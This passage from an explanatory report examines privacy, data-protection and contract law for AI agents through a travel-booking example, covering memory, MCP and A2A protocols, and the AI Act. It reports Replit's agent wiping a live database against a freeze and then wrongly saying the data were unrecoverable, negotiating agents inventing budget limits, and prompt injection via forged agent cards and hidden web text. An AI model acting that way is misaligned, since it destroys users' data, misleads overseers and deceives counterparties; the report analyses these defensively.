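The commission did not name the companies or publish the wording of their commitments, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what these cover, including whether a company could train on an agent's notes about a message. The commission's objection would seem to apply to such notes too, since the original plans involved data extracted through agents. An employer's contract with its provider should still rule out training on messages, summaries and encodings.

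The statement concerns training, so it does not settle how long an agent may remember a message or what the agent may do with it. The commission and other European authorities will continue to assess training and other data-protection issues with agents.

### What long memory adds and what it leaks

An assistant with a long memory can resume an unfinished booking, avoid the hotel that cancelled last year, and stop asking whether the employee prefers trains. However, most of the evidence for these benefits comes from experiments that also found more disclosure.

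Goel and colleagues measured how memory affects both helpfulness and leaks. They stored personal facts, some suitable for a task and some not, and asked an agent to write a message to an outside recipient. Without memory, 34% of the messages were helpful and 1% of the unsuitable facts leaked. With the stored facts in its working text, the agent wrote helpful messages 95% of the time and leaked 51% of the unsuitable facts. The gain in helpfulness would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where an agent without memory could ask the user for a missing fact.

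The researchers also tried a recall policy, under which a language model checks each retrieved entry before the agent receives it. With this policy, 70% of the messages were helpful and 17% of the unsuitable facts leaked. They argue that the memory system should make these checks because stored data outlast any one agent, several agents may share them, and an agent will use whatever helps with its task.

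Leaks can also accumulate. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested a small model with four billion parameters on tasks that gradually revealed more about a user. After 48 tasks, about 26% of the facts the model should have withheld had leaked at least once. Some of this increase is unavoidable because each task is another chance to leak. But special training kept the figure below 5%, so leaks need not grow in proportion to memory.

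Kaneko and colleagues simulated 80 conversations with each of 300 invented users based on US census records. Memory made the assistant more helpful and, even more clearly, more consistent with what users had said before. With memory, the assistant asked open questions in 10.7% of its replies, compared with 14.2% without it. But by the later conversations, a model could infer more about the users from the accumulated record.

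The assistant caused this by bringing up old details. If a user had once mentioned changing shifts, it might later assume that they worked nights. The user would confirm this and add something new, and the next summary would record all of it. About 38% of replies with memory used a detail from an earlier conversation. A pilot with eight people suggested the same pattern.

Users could not easily stop the process. When simulated users declined to discuss a subject, the next guess about them tended to be the more sensitive one, such as that they had no health insurance. People therefore need a way outside the conversation to inspect and delete memory entries.

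The most successful remedy was an instruction not to state, assume or ask to confirm personal attributes unless the user raised them. The travel assistant could follow it by booking a train without mentioning the bad back that makes the employee dislike flying. In the two models tested, the instruction reduced leakage to about the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in quality. Removing personal details from the user's messages or the stored summaries sacrificed much more of that improvement. Privacy instructions were less effective in the experiments on what agents choose to read, perhaps because a model can control what it writes more easily than it can judge what it needs.

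### Moving a memory to a rival service

A long memory can tie people to one provider. An employee who has corrected an assistant for two years has to start again when switching to a rival, unless the memory can be transferred. Goel and colleagues include portability among the design properties that a memory system's documentation should cover, though their tests do not measure it.

The GDPR already gives people a right to receive a machine-readable copy of data they have provided and, where technically feasible, to have it sent to another company. This right applies only where the processing rests on consent or a contract, which may exclude an assistant used at work. European regulators interpret it as covering records of people's activity, but not conclusions that a company drew from the data. A user who told the assistant to prefer trains could therefore get a copy of that instruction,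 but probably not of the assistant's guess about why.

A user's right to move an agent's memory to another service must not harm other people, so the user cannot simply export notes about 800 correspondents. Numerical encodings of the memory are of little use to a rival service whose software produces different numbers. A short text file of preferences and procedures is easier to move, and the user can read it before sending it. The new service should treat the file as untrusted, since it may contain an instruction that an attacker planted earlier. The user still has to ask the old provider to delete its copy.

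## Limiting what it may pass on to other systems, agents and people

Even an assistant that reads and remembers little has to share some information. To book a hotel room, for example, it must give the hotel the guest's name and dates. The employer can later cut off the assistant's access to a folder or delete a memory entry, but it cannot take back what the hotel has received, so limits on sharing must apply before the assistant sends a message.

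The AEPD warns that an agent with too much freedom to call tools that collect internal information may send out details that nobody needs. Which details are needed depends on the recipient.

| Recipient | What to pass on | Main legal requirement | How a leak would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tool, such as a hotel search | City, dates and number of guests | A processor contract, or a legal basis for disclosure if the operator is a controller | Outgoing requests contain details the search does not use |
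| Another agent of the employer, such as one for expenses | Amount, date, receipt and project | A purpose compatible with the original one | Details from the invitation appear in expense records |
| An agent acting for the hotel | Booking details, without the budget or private reasons | A legal basis, plus any duty of confidence | Offers settle just below the budget, or advertising reaches an address that only this hotel had |
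| A person, such as the organiser | An answer to what they asked | A legal basis, and notice that they are dealing with an AI | The sent folder shows extra details or recipients |

An employer can check for leaks in advance by planting an invented detail, such as a false phone number, in a test mailbox and searching outgoing traffic for it. This catches exact copies but misses paraphrases. For example, a planted note about surgery might go out as "the guest is convalescing".

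### Outside tools and the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared message format that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A hotel-search company can write one connector, called a server, and any agent program that supports the protocol can use it. The project released the current version on 28 July and had listed no newer one in its announcements by late November (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

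A tool call under MCP contains the tool's name and arguments, the protocol version and the name of the calling software. The travel assistant would send a city, two dates and the number of guests as arguments. The standard format has no field for the purpose of the call, or for whether anyone agreed to share a particular argument. If the tool accepts free-text notes, the assistant can paste in the whole invitation.

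Even an ordinary search filter can reveal private information. Suppose the train costs 260 euros of the 900-euro budget, which leaves 640 euros for two nights, or 320 a night. If the assistant searches for rooms under 320 euros, it reveals the employer's limit to the hotel site. The assistant can instead request every room for those dates and filter out those above the limit itself.

Since July, the tool's name also travels in a header outside the body of the message. An employer can route all tool calls through a gateway, a program that checks traffic, and have it allow the hotel search but block a tool that sends e-mail. However, the arguments stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only the headers will let through a hotel search that contains a medical note.

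The protocol has firmer rules about access tokens. A server must check that each token was issued for its own use, and may not pass a client's token on to another service. A token for the hotel search should therefore not work for the mailbox. But WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, notes that authorisation as a whole is still optional in the current version.

MCP's draft specification also requires the program that runs the agent to get the user's explicit consent before exposing data to a server, but it states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Developers have to build the consent screen themselves, and an MCP message contains no proof that they have done so.

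A server can label its tools, for instance as read-only or as reaching outside parties. In a March 2026 post, the project calls these labels hints, because a server can falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only. It recommends network controls, or a sandbox that isolates the program, for anything that needs a guarantee.

A tool can also ask for more information during a call. The release candidate for the July version lets a server do this only while handling a request from the client, so a user should never get a prompt when no request is in progress. The rule does not limit what the server asks for, so a hotel search could request a passport number before showing any prices. The employer's software should refuse requests for anything outside the approved list.

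### Other agents of the same organisation

Purpose limitation also applies to sharing within a company. The employer obtained the organiser's message to arrange a trip. Paying the travel costs is a closely related purpose, so the expenses agent can have the receipt. But a human-resources agent that assesses the employee's fitness for work should not receive a remark about a bad back, because that assessment is not closely related to arranging the trip.

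In the simplest arrangement, the travel assistant fills in a fixed expenses form and sends nothing else. Forwarding the conversation "for context" is easier to program, but it gives the second agent everything the first one read. A shared memory can have the same effect even if the agents never send each other messages.

The employer can test this separation by asking the expenses agent why the employee wanted a step-free room. It should have no answer.

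### Agents acting for someone else

The hotel may have an agent of its own. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which a traveller's agent contacts the agents of hotel and train companies and settles the plan with them. Such agents can communicate through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in April 2025. Its first stable version, 1.0, appeared in March 2026, and a minor update, 1.0.1, followed in May. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support the protocol. The foundation has hosted it since August, alongside MCP.

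Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains the division of labour: MCP connects an agent to a tool, while A2A lets one agent delegate work to another. A booking would run like this:

1. The hotel publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what its agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
2. The assistant reads the card and sends a message. Each message consists of parts, which can be text, files, links or structured data.
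3. The hotel's agent opens a task with its own number. The task can pause while the agent waits for more information or for authorisation.
4. The agent returns the result, such as a booking confirmation, and closes the task.

Neither agent sees the other's tools, memory, language model or plan. This protects the employer, because the hotel's agent cannot search the assistant's memory and has to ask for any information it needs. But it also prevents the employer from seeing what the hotel's agent does with the answers.

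The agent card is a weak point. In part two of the guide, Ghumare describes attackers who copy a trusted card and change only the address, so that the booking details go to them. Others hide instructions for the visiting agent in the card's descriptions. A cryptographic signature on the card reveals any later change, but signatures are optional. Even a valid signature shows only who published the card, so the employer still has to decide whether to trust that publisher.

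The protocol requires the hotel's system to check authorisation whenever somebody reads, lists or cancels a task, but leaves the content of that authorisation to developers. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from a project that builds identity software for agents, points out that a request has no standard field for the operation the caller wants, so the receiving agent infers it from the text. The protocol also does not define how long an approval lasts or how to revoke it, so it is unclear whether an employee who approves a booking has also approved a later change of dates.

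AGNTCY proposes an add-on in which the caller declares the operation in advance. The declaration could only narrow what the caller may do, since otherwise an agent could give itself new powers by declaring them. Nobody has registered such an add-on yet.

Privacy lawyers objected in Data Protection Report's *The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about* (2025) that neither protocol supported common consumer privacy requirements beyond basic authentication and secure transmission. The 2026 versions have better security, but most of the objection still holds. An A2A message has no standard field for "use this only for the booking" or "delete this after checkout". The employer has to put such terms in a contract with the hotel, or rely on the law.

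| Who decides | MCP, version of July 2026 | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol sets a rule | Tokens work only at the server they were issued for | Every operation on a task needs an authorisation check |
| The protocol offers a means | Tool names in headers, labels on tools | Signed cards, pauses for authorisation |
| The developer decides | Whether to require a login, how to obtain consent, which data to send | What an approval covers, whom to trust, which data to send |

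### What the hotel's agent needs to know

The hotel's agent needs different facts at different stages, and some facts it should never learn.

| Fact | When to disclose it |
|---|---|
| Arrival on 11 May, departure on 13 May, one adult | With the first request |
| Need for a step-free room | With the first request |
| Guest's name and a contact address | When booking |
| Card details | When booking, through the payment service |
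| Medical reason for the step-free room | Never |
| Limit of 320 euros a night | Never |
| Other calendar entries, or the organiser's private telephone number | Never |

The limit matters because a seller who knows it has less reason to offer a discount. Suppose the hotel lists the room at 180 euros and would accept 140. An assistant that asks for the best available rate may get something between the two. If it mentions the 320-euro limit, the hotel's agent has good reason to hold out for 180 or to offer a more expensive room. When the hotel's agent asks about the budget, the assistant should decline to answer rather than invent a lower figure, which would be a false statement on the employer's behalf.

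The employer can more easily limit what the assistant passes to the hotel's agent by having it send only fixed data fields, with no free text. The hotel's agent may then be unable to handle an unusual request, such as a late arrival with a bicycle, so the employee would have to write to the hotel themselves.

Experiments suggest that an agent with access to a private fact will often reveal it. In *ConVerse* (2025), Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi tested assistants that dealt with an outside provider's agent on travel, property and insurance tasks. They invented 12 users and wrote 864 attacks, 611 on privacy and 253 on security. The provider's agent made its improper requests during an otherwise plausible conversation. Across seven models, the privacy attacks succeeded in up to 88% of cases, and the stronger models leaked more.

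In *MAGPIE* (2025), Juneja and colleagues tested agents without an attacker. Their 200 tasks required several agents to work together, and the private information directly affected the outcome, so an agent could not simply ignore it. Despite explicit instructions not to disclose this information, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of it and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%.

Both experiments used invented users, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. But the newer models in the workplace scenarios of Gupta and colleagues also passed on facts they should have withheld, even when each user had a separate agent. Leaks are too common for an employer to rely on an instruction such as "do not reveal the budget". One remedy is to split the work so that the agent that talks to the hotel never receives the 320-euro limit, and a separate program compares each offer with the limit and answers "accept"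 or "keep looking". The hotel's agent could still estimate the limit from a long series of refusals, so the program should also cap the number of rounds.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

The assistant also has to answer the organiser, a person who may assume the employee is writing. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are dealing with an AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. It is unnecessary where the fact would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act also exempts certain systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime.

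An e-mail sent from the employee's own address and signed with the employee's name does not make it obvious that an AI wrote it. If the assistant sends the reply by itself, one line at the top is enough: "An AI assistant wrote and sent this message for me." If the employee reads a draft, corrects it and sends it, the organiser is arguably dealing with the employee. It is less clear whether a single automatic confirmation counts as direct interaction with the assistant. Since the organiser may well reply to it and the notice is only one line, the employer has little reason to leave it out.

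The provider has this duty, and an employer that assembles its own assistant can count as the provider. A breach can cost a large company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower amount. The mail program should add the notice automatically, because a language model may leave it out or follow an instruction to drop it.

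Article 50 protects people, so the assistant does not have to give this notice to the hotel's agent. But a receptionist may take over the conversation, and a label on every message covers that case too. The notice does not replace the information that data-protection law requires about how the employer uses the organiser's data.

The rules also need to limit who receives the reply. If the organiser copied 30 participants into the invitation, replying to all would tell them all when the employee is away from home. The rules can allow the assistant to reply only to the organiser's address and require it to ask before adding anyone else.

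### Sending personal data abroad

A tool call can send personal data out of Europe within a second, and the user may not know where the server is. The GDPR allows transfers outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) by three main routes.

An adequacy decision means the European Commission has found a country's data protection good enough, as it has for Japan. The US decision covers only companies that have certified themselves under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, and the challenger appealed.

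Safeguards between the parties are usually standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved. The sender must also check that the destination country's law does not make them ineffective.

**Exceptions for particular situations** cover, among other things, a transfer that is necessary for a contract made in the person's interest.

Suppose the event takes place in Morocco, for which the Commission has made no adequacy decision. The exception covers the booking because a Moroccan hotel cannot reserve a room without the employee's name and dates. Sending the employee's mail every day to a language model in the United States falls outside the exception, because regulators reserve it for occasional transfers and the hotel contract is not in the interest of the 800 correspondents. The employer needs a certified model company or standard clauses for these daily transfers. Accessing data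 stored in Europe from abroad generally counts as a transfer too.

This is hard to plan when an agent chooses its tools as it works. The employer's list of approved services should therefore record where each service and its subcontractors process data, and the software should refuse any service not on the list. Withholding the employee's name until booking also helps. If the assistant asks ten foreign hotels about "one adult, 11 to 13 May" without identifying anyone, only the hotel it chooses needs to receive the employee's personal data.

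### Exchanges between competitors

Some information is risky to share even if it isn't personal data. When competing sellers know each other's current private prices, each can raise its own with less fear that the others will undercut it. American and European competition law can therefore prohibit sellers from exchanging such data, as well as from openly agreeing on prices. The exchange is easy to overlook when it happens through software, because the sellers may never speak to each other.

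RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2022, ProPublica reported that legal experts were concerned the software could lead to cartel-like behaviour, and the federal government later sued. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains a settlement that bars the software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), and another judgment in the same case refers to it as entered.

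The settlement distinguishes between recommending a rent, which it calls runtime operation, and training the model behind the recommendations.

| Data from a competing landlord | For recommending a rent | For training the model |
|---|---|---|
| Public asking rent | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
| Nonpublic data less than 12 months old | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Nonpublic data from a lease still in force | Forbidden | Forbidden, whatever their age |
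| Nonpublic data at least 12 months old, from a lease that has ended | Forbidden | Allowed |

RealPage may not train its models on rents from leases that are still running, which excludes a rent agreed 18 months ago under a two-year lease even though it is old enough. A rent agreed nine months ago under a six-month lease is too recent, although that lease has ended. The models also may not estimate the effect of location for areas smaller than a state. The Justice Department adds that RealPage must stop surveying the market for sensitive information, remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

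Related judgments define the terms broadly. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), which binds a landlord, treats data about a specific property as sensitive if the data could reasonably help determine supply, demand or prices, alone or combined with other properties' data. Another judgment in the case treats an asking price as public if the landlord would tell it to anyone who reasonably presents themselves as a prospective renter.

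The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) questioned whether the ban is complete. It asked how much data entered by property owners RealPage may still use at runtime, and why that use is consistent with the settlement's aims.

These terms bind RealPage, and no court has held that data become safe for every industry after 12 months. Until 2023, American guidance treated some exchanges as safe if the data were more than three months old and the exchange met other conditions. The right age depends on the market. Hotel prices during last year's conference may predict prices during this year's quite well, so a 12-month rule could protect hotel guests less than it protects tenants.

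The rule barely affects an ordinary negotiation between the travel assistant and one hotel, since a buyer and a seller have to discuss the price. The assistant may also mention a rival hotel's quote. The risk is greater when one company supplies negotiating agents to several competing hotels. If those agents draw on pooled occupancy figures and lowest acceptable prices, the arrangement closely resembles the one RealPage had to end. The supplier should keep each hotel's private data out of competing hotels' negotiations, and out of any shared model at least until the data are too old to reveal current pricing.

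Buyers' agents can create the same problem. If a provider's assistants carry thousands of private quotes between the same few hotels every night, each hotel may stay informed of its rivals' prices, even though each user only wanted a cheaper room. A provider can reduce that risk by letting an assistant use a quote only for the trip it was made for.

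## Limiting what it may do

An assistant that reads, stores and shares only what it should can still book the wrong hotel or delete the wrong file. The employer therefore has to decide which actions the assistant may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which it may never take.

### Four settings for an action

Three properties of an action matter most: whether anyone can undo it, whom it affects, and how much it can cost. The AEPD recommends requiring human approval for high-impact actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as permanent deletions, payments and outgoing messages. It also recommends stopping the agent when it does something unusual, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users could add their own limits, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

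An employer can derive a setting for each action by asking four questions in order and stopping at the first yes.

1. Is the action unlawful, outside the task, or capable of serious harm that nobody could repair? Then forbid it.
2. Is it hard to undo, expensive, or important to somebody other than the user? Then require approval.
3. Is the possible loss small each time, but large if the agent repeats the action? Then allow it up to a cap.
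4. Is it free, easy to undo and of concern only to the user? Then allow it.

| Setting | In the travel example |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Comparing trains; adding a provisional calendar entry |
| Allowed up to a cap | Buying a bus ticket; sending one reply to the organiser's address |
| Allowed after approval | Booking a non-refundable room; writing to anyone else; accepting new terms |
| Forbidden | Deleting mail; raising the card's limit; sending money to a private account |

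A cap can limit messages or deleted records as well as spending. The reply to the organiser is a borderline case, because the AEPD treats sent messages as irreversible. But the employee can correct a wrong arrival time with a second message, so a cap of one message to one known address seems enough.

An action may also be reversible only for a limited time. If a hotel allows free cancellation until the evening before arrival, a wrong booking made weeks ahead costs nothing to cancel, but one made on the day of arrival costs the full price.

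An action is easy to misjudge in isolation. Artzt and deVadoss point out in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that each step may look minor even when the whole chain affects someone's job or credit. Suppose a recruitment agent moves an application to an archive folder. Anyone can move it back with one click, but if nobody opens the folder before the vacancy closes, the applicant loses the chance of getting the job. The employer should therefore classify the move by its likely result.

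### Four levels of autonomy

The AEPD describes four ways of dividing work between an agent and a person:

- **The agent proposes and the human operates.** The assistant lists three trains, and the employee buys a ticket.
- **The agent and the human collaborate.** The assistant fills in the booking form, and the employee corrects the dates and pays.
- **The agent operates and the human is consulted or approves.** The assistant prepares the whole booking but waits for a yes before paying.
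- **The agent operates and the human observes.** The assistant books and pays, while the employee receives notifications and can stop it.

The agency treats the level as a design decision for the controller, who should justify it with evidence and document it for each use of personal data. One trip can involve several levels. For example, the assistant might search under observation but pay only after approval. Observation works best for reversible actions, because a notification that the assistant has paid for a non-refundable room comes too late to help.

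### An agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He reported that he had told the agent in writing to make no further changes, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

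Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the agent, whose credentials still allowed it to delete the data. The "forbidden" setting would have stopped the deletion if the database had enforced it, by giving the agent an account that could read live records but not delete them. The agent could have made its changes on a copy. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced automatic separation of development and live databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

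A limit of, say, ten deleted records per task would also have prevented most of the damage. An approval step would have worked only if the software had blocked the command until Lemkin approved it. The data could be recovered because a backup existed, but an employer should not rely on the agent to determine whether there is one.

### Decisions about people: Article 22

Some actions need a person because the law says so. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects on them, or affects them in a similarly significant way. European regulators read this as a prohibition with exceptions, so people do not have to object first. An organisation may let a machine decide alone in three situations:

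- the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract between the organisation and the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It may use sensitive data, such as health data, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards in either case. It must also tell people that it makes such decisions and explain their logic and possible consequences. The AEPD adds that organisations must consider the limits on automated decisions about children.

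As an example that falls outside Article 22, the AEPD describes an agent that searches the internet for events, summarises them and sends them to employees according to their declared interests. An agent that ranks news for a reader is much the same. If it ranks an article too low, the reader misses it but can still find it elsewhere.

An agent that rejects a job applicant clearly falls within Article 22. According to the AEPD, an effect is significant if it can strongly influence a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, last a long time, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. A rejection can do all of these. An agent that ranks news may use nearly the same software as a recruiter's agent, and it would raise the same concern if it hid job advertisements from older readers.

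An employer would find it hard to rely on the exceptions when assessing applicants. Regulators' guidelines accept that a firm with tens of thousands of applications may need automated shortlisting to conclude a contract, but a firm with 40 could have staff read them all. Consent is doubtful too, because applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse.

The employer could have the agent propose rejections and a recruiter confirm them, but this helps only if the recruiter really decides. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision if a lender relied heavily on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. An agent at the AEPD's lowest level of autonomy, which only proposes, can therefore still fall under Article 22 if the recruiter routinely follows its proposals. Artzt and deVadoss similarly want human review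 at clear thresholds and a higher standard for jobs, housing, healthcare, finance and public benefits. They consider oversight meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm.

Most of the travel assistant's actions do not reach this threshold, but they still need limits. The AEPD notes that an agent with permission to send e-mails or transfer files can breach confidentiality without making any decision under Article 22.

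### Reform in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The United Kingdom relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have been in force since February 2026. An organisation may now generally make significant, solely automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal bases, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

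The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data. A British employer could let an agent reject applicants based on their qualifications, provided it offers those safeguards and complies with the rest of data-protection law and with equality law. If the agent also used health information, the employer would need explicit consent, or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest. The change moves much of the protection from before the decision to after it, so that protection depends more on applicants noticing a mistake and complaining.

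The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. Under the new wording, a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would help the firm with 40 applications. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have dropped the change. Industry still wanted the change, and SP ČR (2026), a Czech industry confederation, was still raising Article 22 in a June statement on the Council's position.

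The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had not yet adopted one and that none of the package was law. An employer in the EU should therefore plan for the existing Article 22 to apply.

### When an agent's purchase binds the user

If the assistant books a room, the employer usually owes the price. For more than 25 years, American law has addressed software that makes contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act likewise protects such contracts if the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

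In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) examine how these statutes fit AI agents. They argue that a contract's validity depends on whether somebody deployed the system with authorisation and whether it acted within the scope of that authorisation. An instruction such as "negotiate the best available terms" leaves the choice to the agent, so under the law of agency, whoever gave the instruction bears the risk of a bad choice. Being surprised by the agent's choice is not a complete defence, because human agents also surprise their principals.

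Apparent authority can also bind an employer to a booking it did not allow. Suppose the assistant books a room for 1,100 euros, although the employer had told it to spend no more than 900 on the whole trip. The hotel didn't know about the limit and saw the employer's account and a working card, so it could reasonably believe that the assistant had authority to book. The employer has good reason to keep its budget secret from the hotel, but a secret limit may not release it from the contract. The employer should therefore set the limit on the card, so that a payment above it is declined.

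Other countries mostly reach a similar result through ordinary contract law. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Countries may also adopt an optional rule that bars the other party from relying on an action if that party knew, or should have known, that the user could not reasonably have expected the action. The model law applies only in countries that enact it.

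### After a mistake

The American statute lets an individual undo an error made in dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. For example, an employee who types "11 rooms" instead of "1 room" on a hotel's automated page can cancel if the page offered no chance to correct the error, the employee promptly notifies the hotel, and nobody has used the rooms. The rule as written does not help if the employee's own assistant orders 11 rooms.

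The employer then has to rely on the general law of mistake. American courts usually release one side from a contract because of its own mistake only if the other side knew or should have known of the mistake, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. A hotel might be expected to question a booking of 11 rooms for one guest, but it has no reason to question a booking of one room on the wrong date.

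When software makes a trade, it may be unclear whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020, a fault on a trading platform led to automated sales of a digital currency at about 250 times the market price. The platform reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had been mistaken about the price. To decide whether the seller had known of any mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the seller's software. He had not set the price to exploit such a mistake, so the court held that the platform had breached its contract by reversing the trades. This reasoning suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is much harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose the price.

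Other protections have gaps. Consumers in the EU can cancel many online purchases within 14 days, but this right does not cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates or purchases made by an employer. American law limits what cardholders owe for unauthorised use of a credit card, but the limit does not cover use by someone with actual or apparent authority. A user who gave an agent the card may find it hard to dispute a charge. The seller's cancellation terms often matter most, and the agent can filter for refundable rates before it books.

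### Agents that negotiate

Gervais and Nay also tested what agents do with a broad mandate. Two AI agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions with varying starting conditions. The researchers told the buyer's agent to minimise cost, keep flexibility and get access to the source code. They told the seller's agent to maximise revenue, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither agent received a contract template or a list of tactics.

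Every session ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half of the permitted rounds. The final contracts contained provisions that were not in the instructions. The agents also made extreme opening offers, invented budget ceilings and claimed cost constraints that their instructions did not mention. Gervais and Nay say this strategic misrepresentation is a predictable result of giving an agent a goal and letting it choose the strategy. They add that under American agency law, a principal is generally bound by misrepresentations within the agent's authority. An employer could thus be liable for its assistant's false statement about the employer's budget, even if it never told the assistant to lie.

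The experiment shows that such statements can arise without instructions, but Gervais and Nay do not report how often. The coding agent Claude Code built, ran and provisionally evaluated most of the experiment with little human direction. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also makes independent checks of the transcripts more important. The perfect rate of agreement may mean that a fair deal was always available, or that the agents preferred a poor deal to none.

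The safeguards against leaks to the hotel's agent also help with both problems. Fixed data fields leave no room for an invented budget, and a separate program that checks offers against the limit can reject a poor deal the assistant would accept.

### Accepting terms and giving consent

A purchase often involves accepting terms that can matter more than the price. They may start a paid subscription after a free month, send disputes to private arbitration, or let the site sell the buyer's data. A spending cap does not stop an agent from accepting such terms, because accepting them may cost nothing at the time.

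Under the GDPR, consent to the use of personal data must be an informed and unambiguous indication of the person's own wishes. If the assistant clicks "accept all" to make a cookie banner disappear, the employee has expressed no wish about those cookies and may not know that the banner existed. The website's legal basis for using the data is then doubtful, but it will probably collect the data anyway. A standing instruction to refuse optional cookies carries less risk, because refusing them permits no additional data collection.

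The AEPD accepts new relationships with outside services only if the user is not mistaken about whom they are dealing with and the agent cannot consent automatically without some control. It suggests, among other measures, replacing the user's identity with single-use tokens, so that an agent's click does not create an effective consent or contract in the user's name. This works for comparing prices, but not for booking a hotel room, which requires the guest's real identity.

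For bookings, a person can approve the terms of each permitted site once, and the software can record the version. If the terms change, the assistant stops and asks for approval. It can also list what changed, and the AEPD sees checking suppliers' terms as a promising use for agents. Someone with the authority to bind the employer should still decide whether to accept the terms. An ordinary employee may not have that authority for anything beyond booking a room or a ticket.

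### Signed payment mandates

With a stored card number, the hotel can confirm only that the payer's card is valid. A signed payment mandate also records what the payer agreed to. It works in five steps.

1. The employee sets the conditions: a room from 11 to 13 May, at most 640 euros in total, from either of two named hotel companies, with the mandate expiring at 6 p.m. on Friday.
2. The employee's phone displays these conditions and signs them with a secret key, which a fingerprint or PIN unlocks.
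3. The assistant finds a room. The hotel returns a signed offer with its name, the dates and the exact price.
4. The payment service checks both signatures and compares the offer with the mandate. It refuses a price of 641 euros, a third hotel company or a payment at 6.01 p.m.
5. After the payment, it marks the mandate as used and keeps both documents in case of a dispute.

Google announced a system of this kind, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. In its original version, a "cart mandate" records the user's approval of a finished basket, while an "intent mandate" sets the conditions under which an agent may buy when the user is away, for example when tickets go on sale at night. The cart mandate is safer because the user sees the final price and seller.

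European payment rules already contain part of this idea. For most online payments, they require strong authentication of the payer, with a code that is valid only for a specific amount and recipient. This requirement protects against an agent that changes the price afterwards, but makes it harder to arrange payments while the user is away.

Checking a payment against a mandate does not show whether the assistant chose well. If hidden text on a web page causes it to book the worse of the two hotels for 639 euros, the payment still meets every condition. The conditions shown on the phone must also come from software that the assistant cannot alter. Otherwise an attacker could display one amount and have the employee sign for another.

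### Choosing a spending cap

A lower cap prevents more losses but requires more approvals. The following example compares two caps on single purchases, using invented figures. Suppose a department's assistant makes 1,000 purchases a year: 600 at 40 euros, 300 at 150 euros and 100 at 600 euros. It gets 2% wrong at each price, and each wrong purchase is a total loss. A person must approve every purchase above the cap and is assumed, for now, to notice every error.

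With a cap of 100 euros, only the 600 small purchases go through unchecked. The expected loss is 600 × 0.02 × 40, or 480 euros. A cap of 200 euros also lets through the 300 medium ones, which adds 300 × 0.02 × 150, or 900 euros.

| Rule | Expected loss a year | Approvals a year |
|---|---|---|
| No approval for any purchase | 2,580 euros | 0 |
| Approval above 200 euros | 1,380 euros | 100 |
| Approval above 100 euros | 480 euros | 400 |

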